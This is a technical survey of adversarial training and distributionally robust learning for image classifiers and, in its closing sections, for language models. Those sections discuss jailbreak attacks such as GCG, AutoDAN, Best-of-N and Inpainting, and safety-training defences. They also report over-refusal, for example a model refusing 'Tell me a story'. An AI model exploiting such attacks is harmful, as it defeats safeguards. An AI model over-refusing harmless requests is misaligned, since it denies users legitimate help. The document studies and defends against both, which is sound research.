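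They found the same pattern on four datasets, including SVHN, which has photographs of house numbers. The table gives test error under attack in per cent, at the best checkpoint and at the end of training, for limits on the change to each pixel and on the Euclidean length of the perturbation:

| Dataset | Per-pixel limit, best / final | Euclidean limit, best / final |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0 / 45.6 | 25.2 / 26.4 |
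| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 / 51.4 | 28.4 / 31.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 / 78.6 | 56.8 / 62.5 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 / 85.5 | 63.0 / 94.8 |

Stopping early avoids most of the damage. With a ResNet-18 and 1,000 held-out training images to choose the stopping point, Rice and colleagues got a test error of 46.9% under attack, compared with 46.7% at the checkpoint that was best on the test set. Early stopping also accounted for much of the field's apparent progress. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached an error of 42.3%. TRADES, a later method that had seemed clearly better than PGD training, had a reported error of 43.4% on the same architecture and attack. When TRADES ran to the end of its schedule, its error rose to 50.6%.

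Other remedies did no better on their own. Penalties on parameter size, blanking out patches of each image and blending pairs of images all gave final errors between 48.8% and 55.2%. Wider networks were more robust but still overfitted, and smoother learning-rate schedules made the rise in error more gradual but did not prevent it.

Rice and colleagues got a larger improvement by adding 500,000 images that an ordinary classifier had labelled. Late in training, test error under attack averaged 47.1% and varied widely from epoch to epoch, but the best checkpoint reached 40.2%. The extra data was the only addition that clearly improved on early stopping alone, which fits the theory that robust learning needs more examples.

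### Training on the perturbed data of one checkpoint

Each PGD search turns the training data into a new dataset, which changes as the network changes. Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, tested whether these datasets become harder to learn from. They saved the network at several points during adversarial training and used each saved network to perturb both the training and the test images. They then trained a fresh network in the ordinary way on the perturbed training images and tested it on the perturbed test images. The perturbations stayed fixed and did not adapt to the fresh network.

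For a wide network on CIFAR-10, the fresh network's test error was 3.6% with perturbations from checkpoint 80 and 23.89% with those from checkpoint 120. Robust overfitting set in between these checkpoints. On CIFAR-100, the error rose from 19% to 48.99%. On MNIST, where robust overfitting did not occur, the error stayed low throughout. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on parameter size, reduced both the overfitting and the fresh network's error.

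The 3.6% error is slightly below the figure of about 4% that Tian and Mao quote for ordinary training on clean images, so the earlier perturbations did not make the task harder and may have made it easier. The attack uses each test image's true label, so the perturbation can contain a clue to that label. Such clues would become less useful if later perturbations were less consistent.

Tian and Mao measured consistency by starting PGD from two random points in the ball around the same image and recording the squared distance between the results. They call the average squared distance local dispersion. Under assumptions about the smoothness of the loss and the data, they proved that the gap between training and test loss on n perturbed examples is at most a term proportional to √(dispersion/n), plus other terms of order 1/√n. During training, the perturbations became shorter but pointed in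 more varied directions, and dispersion rose.

They suspect that the decision boundary becomes jagged as the network memorises its training data. The evidence is a correlation, and an upper bound on the gap that grows with dispersion does not prove that the gap itself grows. Other explanations remain possible. The researchers who developed BETA blamed the surrogate loss, and Tian and Mao note that two further explanations seem to contradict each other, since one is based on examples with high adversarial loss and the other on examples with low loss.

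### Treating adversarial risk as ordinary risk

A distributional view can make it possible to bound the worst-case loss on new data with standard statistical tools. Tu, Zhang and Tao, in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, start from the fact that a model's per-example worst-case loss under P equals its ordinary expected loss under a nearby distribution P′. Because P′ depends on the model, bounds for one fixed distribution do not apply. But P′ always lies in the order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius ε around P, so the worst-case expected loss over that ball is an upper bound for every model. The dual formula rewrites this upper bound as λε plus an average over examples, minimised over the multiplier λ. The remaining step is to bound the difference between that average on the training data and under P, for all models and all relevant values of λ at once.

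For bounded losses on a bounded data space, the result holds for every model in the class with probability at least 1 − η:

worst-case loss on new data ≤ (average clean training loss) + λ⁺ε + (24C + 12√π ΛD)/√n + M√(log(1/η)/(2n)).

Here λ⁺ is the lowest penalty at which the adversary gains nothing by moving the training examples, C measures the size of the class of loss functions, D is the diameter of the data space, and M is the largest possible loss. Λ is the width of the range of penalties to search. Λ is zero when ε = 0, which leaves the usual bound for ordinary learning. It shrinks for large ε, because a penalty above M/ε would total more than any loss the adversary could cause.

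More data does not remove the term λ⁺ε, which can be much larger than the true effect of an attack. In the earlier case, all the data sit at 0, the loss is zero out to a distance of 1 and then rises with slope 1, and ε = 0.5. No per-example attack can raise the loss, but λ⁺ is close to 1 if the data space extends far enough, so the bound adds almost 0.5. For deep networks, Tu and colleagues bound λ⁺ by the product of every layer's largest stretching factor, which can be enormous.

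### Balls that shrink and balls that stay the same size

One may use a Wasserstein ball because the true distribution P is unknown, or because the data will change. In the first case, the ball around the training distribution Pₙ has to be large enough to contain P with high probability. The worst-case expected loss over the ball is then an upper bound on the true expected loss. As the amount of data grows, Pₙ gets closer to P, so the radius can shrink to zero.

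The radius needed for the ball to contain P may shrink extremely slowly in high dimensions. When the dimension d is at least three, the general bound on the expected order-1 distance between Pₙ and P falls like n^(−1/d). CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so this factor is 50,000^(−1/3,072), or about 0.996. Halving it would take 2³⁰⁷² times as many images. Other proofs don't require the ball to contain P. In the linear regression results, for example, the radius shrinks roughly like 1/√n.

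In the second case, the radius describes an attack or a shift. More data doesn't weaken either one, so the radius should stay at ε as the dataset grows. The statistical question is whether the worst case around Pₙ approaches the worst case around P. To guard against sampling error as well, the learner can use a ball of radius ε + r around Pₙ, where r is at least the distance from Pₙ to P. By the triangle inequality, this ball contains every distribution within ε of P.

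Birrell and Shen prove guarantees for the fixed radius. Let V be the lowest worst-case loss that any model in the class can achieve around P, and Vₙ the same quantity around Pₙ. Let β be an upper bound on the loss, and let Dₙ measure the complexity of the class of loss functions. For any t > 0, the probability that V exceeds Vₙ by at least 2Dₙ + t is at most exp(−2nt²/β²). The same bound holds with V and Vₙ exchanged. They also prove that, with high probability, a solution of the training problem is nearly optimal for the true problem.

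The theorem requires independent samples and a bounded loss whose rate of change with the input has the same limit for every model. It covers the usual hard limit on how far each example can move, as well as softer penalties that let an example move outside its ball. Earlier guarantees for transport-based DRO covered only Wasserstein balls of finite order.

With β = 1, n = 50,000 and t = 0.01, the probability is at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005%. The input dimension can affect the bound only through Dₙ, which goes to zero under suitable assumptions but could still be large for a deep network and a realistic dataset.

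### Central limit theorems

A central limit theorem describes the random variation of an estimate as well as limiting the size of that variation. In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) prove two such theorems for a simplified form of adversarial training. The learner may use any measurable classifier that outputs class probabilities, and the loss is one minus the probability of the correct class. The adversary moves the data within each class, subject to a transport cost. Let R(P) be the value of this game when the learner moves first.

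By their first theorem, √n(R(Pₙ) − E[R(Pₙ)]) converges to a normal distribution with mean zero and variance equal to that of g(x, y), the optimal solution of the dual problem. The theorem assumes that the cost is a symmetric, strictly convex function of the displacement that grows faster than distance and meets a further geometric condition. One such cost is distance raised to a power p > 1, divided by εᵖ.

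The theorem also requires g to be unique. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes with densities and connected supports, as long as the best attack does not pair off all the data of one class with all the data of the other. If it does, g is not unique, because one can add a constant to g on one class and subtract it on the other, which changes the variance in the formula.

This theorem is centred on the average of R(Pₙ) over random samples, not on R(P), so it does not determine how biased the training value is. The second theorem addresses this by adding random noise with a smooth density to the data. The smoothed training value minus the smoothed true value, multiplied by √n, then converges to a normal distribution. This theorem also requires a unique g and a limit on how spread out the data are. Its result applies to the smoothed problem, whose value can differ from that of the original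 problem.

The paper's bound on the learner's performance depends on the dimension of the data, unlike the 1/√n scale in both theorems. The robust classifier fitted to Pₙ has an excess worst-case loss of at most a constant times the order-1 Wasserstein distance between Pₙ and P. For data with a finite third moment, the expected excess is at most of order n^(−1/2) in one dimension, slightly more in two, and n^(−1/d) in d ≥ 3 dimensions. If the data are bounded and lie in a lower-dimensional set, roughly that set's dimension takes the place of d in the rate. Even in 20 dimensions, halving the bound takes about a million times as much data.

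The limit theorems do not cover the standard attack, which allows any move up to ε without penalty and none beyond it. Kim and Kwon show why with three equally common classes at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Distance is the sum of the changes in the two coordinates, and the adversary can move each point by up to 1. It can move all three classes to (0, 0), where the learner can only guess, so the error (the value of the game) is 2/3. If the third class starts at (−1.001, 0) instead, the adversary can no longer make it coincide with either of the others. The learner then has to guess only between the other two, so this shift of 0.001 halves the error to 1/3.

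Birrell and Shen can include the hard limit because they assume the loss has a maximum rate of change. If an example moves by 0.001, its worst loss within ε changes by at most 0.001 times that rate. Kim and Kwon allow any measurable classifier, including one that changes its answer abruptly at a boundary.

### Robustness to most perturbations

Another approach is to weaken the requirement instead of restricting the classifier. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) draw perturbations at random from the permitted set and count an example as an error only if more than a share ρ of its perturbations is misclassified. For other losses, they replace each example's maximum loss with the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ, then average over examples as before.

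Suppose an example has a loss of 1 under 97% of perturbations, 5 under 2.5% and 9 under 0.5%. Its maximum loss is 9. The new value is 5 with ρ = 0.01 and 1 with ρ = 0.05. A user can choose ρ in advance because it has a direct meaning, unlike the strength of an entropy reward.

Robey and colleagues argue that adversarial training gives up accuracy to guard against a few rare perturbations. Their method beat all the others they tried by six percentage points when tested on CIFAR-10 for robustness to 99% of the perturbations in the ball, and it needed much less computation than adversarial training. They state that their method needs no more examples than training on the average loss, whereas adversarial training can need arbitrarily many.

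The class built by Montasser and colleagues illustrates this advantage. Each classifier fails only at isolated spots, which a random perturbation hits with probability zero, so every classifier in the class is probabilistically robust. But for any fixed tolerance ρ above zero, a small change to the construction makes proper learning fail again. In the modified class, all classifiers fail on a shared region that fills exactly a share ρ of every ball, and each classifier's isolated spots become tiny regions outside it. A classifier then exceeds the tolerance on exactly the points in its subset. The sample-size advantage therefore cannot hold for every class at a fixed tolerance, although a slightly higher tolerance would restore it here.

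A more practical objection is that an attacker doesn't choose perturbations at random. Suppose a linear classifier gives 3,072 inputs the same weight a. A random perturbation, uniform between −ε and ε at each input, changes the score with a standard deviation of 32aε, so an image whose score is 75aε from the boundary passes the test at ρ = 0.01. The worst perturbation changes the score by 3,072aε, about 41 times as much as the attacker needs. Tightening the tolerance to one in a million raises the required distance to about 152aε, which is still only a twentieth of the worst-case change. Probabilistic robustness suits perturbations that arise by chance, such as sensor noise, but it gives little assurance against an attacker who can compute gradients.

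## Using both maxima at once

An adversary can alter every example and also choose how much each altered example counts. The learner then solves

min over θ of max over Q in U of E_Q[max over δ in S of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y)].

The inner maximum makes each example as hard as the permitted perturbations allow. The outer maximum then shifts weight towards the examples, or groups of examples, that still have the highest losses. For the two examples in the opening table, with a cap of 0.75 on either weight, the worst-case losses are:

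| | Equal weights | Weights up to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 2 | 2.5 |
| Separate shifts | 6 | 6.5 |

If Q can only reweight examples, the outer maximum doesn't change the search for perturbations. Weights are never negative, so the perturbation that maximizes an example's loss is the best choice whatever weight the example gets. During training, we can therefore attack each example as usual and then compute the weights from the resulting losses. Computing the weights adds almost no time.

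### Worst-class adversarial training

Adversarial training can make a classifier far more robust on some classes than on others, because the average loss doesn't depend on which classes the losses come from. In *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against PGD. Its accuracy under attack was 51.4% on average, but about 74% for the best class and 23.5% for the worst. The classes are the same size, so a shortage of examples can't explain the gap. In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025) found accuracy under attack of 71.9% for ships and 21.2% for cats. They suggest that cats are easier to confuse because they resemble dogs, birds and deer.

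Pethick and colleagues minimise the average loss of the worst class, after perturbing every image separately. This is group DRO with classes as the groups and perturbed images as the data. Their method, class focused online learning (CFOL), applies Focused Online Learning (FOL) to classes instead of single examples. It picks a class by FOL's sampling rule, perturbs a random image from that class with PGD, updates the network on the result, and adjusts the class's weight according to the loss. The number of steps in the guarantee then grows with the number of classes instead of the number of examples. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent under a 20-step PGD attack:

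| Training method | Average | Worst 20% of classes | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.4 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| FOL, weights on images | 51.1 | 24.8 | 23.7 |
| CVaR, weights on classes | 51.7 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| CFOL, weights on classes | 50.1 | 33.0 | 32.0 |

Reweighting single images left worst-class accuracy almost unchanged, probably because every class contains some hard images. CFOL raised worst-class accuracy by 8.5 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points. The exact size of the worst-class gain is uncertain because worst-class accuracy had a standard deviation of about 5 points over three runs. But CFOL also raised worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack, from 12.6% to 20.7%. On STL-10, another ten-class image dataset, it raised worst-class accuracy from 5.9% to 12.3%. On CIFAR-100, worst-class accuracy rose from 0% to 4%, a gain of four test images,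 while average accuracy fell from 28.2% to 25.2%.

Zhi and colleagues let the adversary choose class weights from a χ² ball of radius r, and use the formula for that ball, which is the mean of the class losses plus √(r · Var). Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, their method reached 32.3% accuracy on the worst class and 46.6% on average, compared with 18.8% and 47.0% for standard adversarial training. WAT, an earlier method with exponential class weights, came close with 30.9% and 46.8%.

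They report that a larger radius often makes training fail, and attribute this to excessive caution. Their formula may also contribute, because it allows negative weights. At r = 0.5, a class whose loss is more than 1.41 standard deviations below the mean gets a negative weight, so training pushes that class's loss up. With 100 classes, a batch of 128 images also gives a very noisy estimate of each class's loss. On CIFAR-100, the method raised worst-class accuracy only from 1% to 2%.

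Other approaches change the inner maximum instead. One of the methods that *GF-Score* (2026) surveys adapts the strength of the attack to each class.

### One ambiguity set for moving and reweighting

The two maxima can also come from a single ambiguity set. Birrell and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, measure the cost of turning P into Q in two stages. The adversary first reweights P, paying an f-divergence, and then moves the reweighted examples, paying a transport cost. The distance from P to Q is the smallest total cost, and the ambiguity set contains every Q within a budget r. With KL as the divergence, the worst case is

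min over λ > 0 of λr + λ log E_P[exp(φ_λ(z)/λ)], where φ_λ(z) = sup over z′ of ℓ(z′) − λc(z, z′)

and c(z, z′) is the cost of moving an example from z to z′. The same price λ controls how far examples move and how strongly the weights favour high losses. If moves up to ε are free and longer ones are impossible, φ_λ is the per-example worst case. The formula then gives the nested objective with a KL ball, so the nested objective is itself a form of DRO. Making movement very expensive leaves an adversary that only reweights. Making it very cheap, and shrinking the budget to match, leaves one that only moves examples.

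Birrell and Ebrahimi added this reweighting to three existing methods without changing their transport costs. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.4% to 48.6% for UDR, from 49.1% to 51.8% for TRADES, and from 48.2% to 50.6% for MART. Some of the gain for TRADES and MART is possible without reweighting, since versions that let examples leave the ε-ball with a penalty, as UDR does, reached 49.9% and 49.1%.

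There is little theoretical reason to expect more from weights on single examples. Suppose an example counts as an error whenever some permitted perturbation fools the classifier. The earlier theorem on error counts then applies to these robust errors, so ranking classifiers by their f-divergence worst case gives the same order as ranking them by average robust error. Any improvement in average robust accuracy has to come from the surrogate loss or the path training takes.

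Birrell and Shen extended their finite-sample guarantees to this combination of moving and reweighting, but only for classification. Their bound on the probability of failure includes a separate term for each class, and each term shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows.

### Continuous adversarial training of language models

For a language model, the examples are harmful requests and the desired output is a refusal. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an attacker can't change a prompt by a small amount as one can change a pixel. Searching over token sequences is possible but slow. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, instead perturb the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model:

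1. Take a harmful prompt x, a refusal y, and a harmful response ŷ that the model should not give.
2. Add a separate vector to each token's embedding, no longer than 5% to 10% of the average embedding. Adjust these vectors for ten gradient steps to make ŷ more likely.
3. Hold the perturbation δ fixed and update the model to lower −log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ).

The first term in step 3 trains the model towards the refusal, and the second trains it away from the harmful response. Each prompt gets its own perturbation, as in adversarial training on images. The attack and the learner have slightly different objectives, because the attack is optimized only to make ŷ more likely, while the learner's loss also includes the refusal.

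A model could do well on this loss by refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues prevent this with two methods, CAT and CAPO. CAT also trains on ordinary conversations. CAPO doesn't need that data. It measures how much the model's preference for y over ŷ has grown since training began, h = [log p(y) − log p(ŷ)] − [log p₀(y) − log p₀(ŷ)], where p₀ is the original model on the unperturbed prompt. The loss is (h − 1/(2β))², so training stops increasing h once it reaches 1/(2β), and a smaller β requires a larger change.

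Training took 299 times less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that attacks the text itself. The resulting models were also more robust to attacks on text, although training perturbed only embeddings. Fine-tuning the same way without perturbations did not improve robustness, so the perturbations are essential. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. For a simplified linear transformer, it derives an upper bound on the loss under text attacks, and this bound falls as the radius of the embedding perturbations grows.

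A model with a low attack success rate can still fail in other ways. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". The harmful prompts in its training data were mostly commands, and the model had learned to refuse commands. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore wrote 40 harmless commands to test for over-refusal. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) raises the concern that a model trained to open with a refusal may not learn to recover once it has begun an unsafe answer.

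### WARDEN: unequal weights on attacked prompts

CAT and CAPO give every attacked prompt the same weight. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARDEN, which replaces this equal weighting with a KL worst case and leaves the attack unchanged. In each batch, WARDEN applies the dual formula for a KL ball of radius r to the prompts' losses after the attack. A small constant κ prevents division by zero, so a prompt with loss L gets a weight proportional to exp(L/(λ + κ)) instead of exp(L/λ). One version solves for λ in every batch, and another learns it gradually along with the model.

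At r = 0.1, a common setting in their experiments, the reweighting is mild. In a batch of 64, a single prompt can get at most about a tenth of the total weight, six times its usual share.

They tested the models on 40 harmful behaviours from the HarmBench benchmark under four conditions: direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. Attack success below is the average over the four conditions. The last column is the share of the 40 harmless commands that the model answered. All figures are percentages, without WARDEN and then with it:

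| Model and base method | How WARDEN sets λ | Attack success | Harmless commands answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | Solved per batch | 22.62 / 12.13 | 97.5 / 47.5 |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | Solved per batch | 44.12 / 20.63 | 97.5 / 95 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | Solved per batch | 10.63 / 6.50 | 97.5 / 97.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | Solved per batch | 6.25 / 4.50 | 100 / 100 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | Learned | 6.25 / 0.00 | 100 / 65 |

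The best evidence for reweighting comes from Mistral-7B, where attack success fell by more than half and the model still answered nearly all the harmless commands. On direct requests alone, it failed on 13 behaviours, down from 27. The improvement on Zephyr-7B is much less convincing because the model also refused more than half of the harmless commands. Llama-3-8B with a learned λ resisted every attack but refused 14 of the 40 harmless commands.

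The smaller differences in the table may be noise. With 40 behaviours, one behaviour changes the success rate in one condition by 2.5 percentage points. Two copies of the same baseline, the CAT version of Llama-3-8B, also differed by more than the improvement from solving for λ on this model. The released copy had an attack success rate of 1.25%, while the copy that Zhang and colleagues retrained had 6.25%.

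On Mistral-7B with CAPO, attack success depended heavily on how λ was chosen. It was 53.6% with λ fixed at 5, 36.9% when λ started at 5 and then adapted, and 20.6% when WARDEN solved for λ in every batch. For a small radius r, the best λ + κ is roughly the standard deviation of the batch's losses divided by √(2r), or 2.2 standard deviations at r = 0.1. Solving for λ therefore keeps the reweighting equally strong as the losses become more alike, whereas with a fixed λ the weights drift towards uniform. This doesn't explain why fixing λ did worse than plain CAPO, which had an attack success of 44.1%. Attack success was lowest at a radius of about 0.1 and rose for larger radii, probably because a few prompts then dominated training.

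### Distributional Adversarial Training: more prompts, equal weights

Reweighting cannot add a kind of prompt that the training data lack. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that this is why adversarially trained models can fail when someone merely translates a request or puts it in the past tense. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), draws prompts from a broader distribution and then perturbs each one's embeddings as in CAT. Its objective is

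min over θ of E over sampled prompts[max over δ of ℓ(θ; x + δ)],

plus a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations. There is no maximum over distributions, so despite its name DAT is per-example adversarial training on better data.

A separate language model writes 1,000 candidate prompts for each harmful behaviour, and DAT keeps the 16 that work best on the model before training. This selection favours hard prompts, but it happens only once, and all the selected prompts then count equally. A DRO adversary would keep changing the weights as the model improved.

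Hu and colleagues tested Llama3-8B on 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, another benchmark. They used five attacks, including Best-of-N and Inpainting, and counted a behaviour under "any attack" if at least one of the five succeeded. XSTest measures how often a model complies with harmless requests that it might mistake for harmful ones. All figures are percentages:

| Training method | Best-of-N success | Inpainting success | Any-attack success | XSTest compliance |
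|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Broader prompts, no perturbation | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

Used alone, CAT and the broader prompts each left the model open to at least one attack on 88% of behaviours. CAT stopped Best-of-N but not Inpainting, and the broader prompts did the reverse. Only the combination resisted both attacks.

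On Qwen2.5-14B, any-attack success was 93% for CAT, 18% for DAT, and 75% for MixAT, which combines embedding perturbations with attacks on the text. Compliance on XSTest fell from 74.8% for the original model to 46.4% for DAT. On Llama3-8B, DAT and CAT both refused far more harmless requests than the original model, but they complied equally often, so the broader prompts did not add to the over-refusal that CAT already caused.

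The size of DAT's advantage depends heavily on the Inpainting test, which generates prompts by the same method used for DAT's training data. Against the other four attacks on Llama3-8B, CAT did about as well as DAT. The test behaviours come from a different benchmark, so DAT did not simply memorise the answers, but its lead might be smaller against new prompts from another source.

Hu and colleagues also bound the gap between the robust loss on prompts from their generator and the robust loss on real prompts that lead to harmful responses. If the absolute value of the loss is at most M, the gap is at most 2M times the average total variation distance between the two distributions of prompts. The bound applies to the generator's full output, but does not account for the selection of 16 prompts out of 1,000 or the error from training on a finite sample.

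### Weak attacks, uneven weights and missing prompts

A model can remain vulnerable because the inner search is weak, the average gives hard prompts too little weight, or the data lack some kinds of prompt. The experiments separate these causes fairly well, since most comparisons change only one of them. Adding perturbations to the broader prompts on Llama3-8B cut Best-of-N success from 88% to 0%, which suggests that the inner search had been too weak. WARDEN keeps the prompts and attack of its base method and changes only how much weight each prompt gets.

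The best evidence for missing data comes from a separate series of runs on Llama3-8B that varied the number of prompts per behaviour. Going from 1 to 16 prompts lowered Inpainting success from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed at about 40%. The kind of prompt also mattered. Training on the 16 least effective prompts per behaviour blocked 39% of Inpainting attacks, fewer than the 46% blocked by training on one effective prompt.

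Some of DAT's advantage over CAT on Qwen2.5-14B may come from a stronger inner search. DAT used 40 attack steps per prompt in training, compared with 20 for CAT. Neither had an effective limit on the size of the perturbation, so the number of steps largely determined how strong the attack was.

Neither study applies WARDEN's weights to DAT's prompts, which would combine all three remedies. Their results are hard to compare because the studies use different behaviours, attacks and definitions of success.

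The causes can also interact. Suppose two prompts have true worst-case losses of 5 and 7, but the search finds a loss of only 3 for the second. With exponential weights at λ = 1, the second prompt gets 12% of the weight instead of the 88% it should get. Reweighting then shifts training away from the prompt on which the search failed, so the outer maximum is reliable only if the inner one is.
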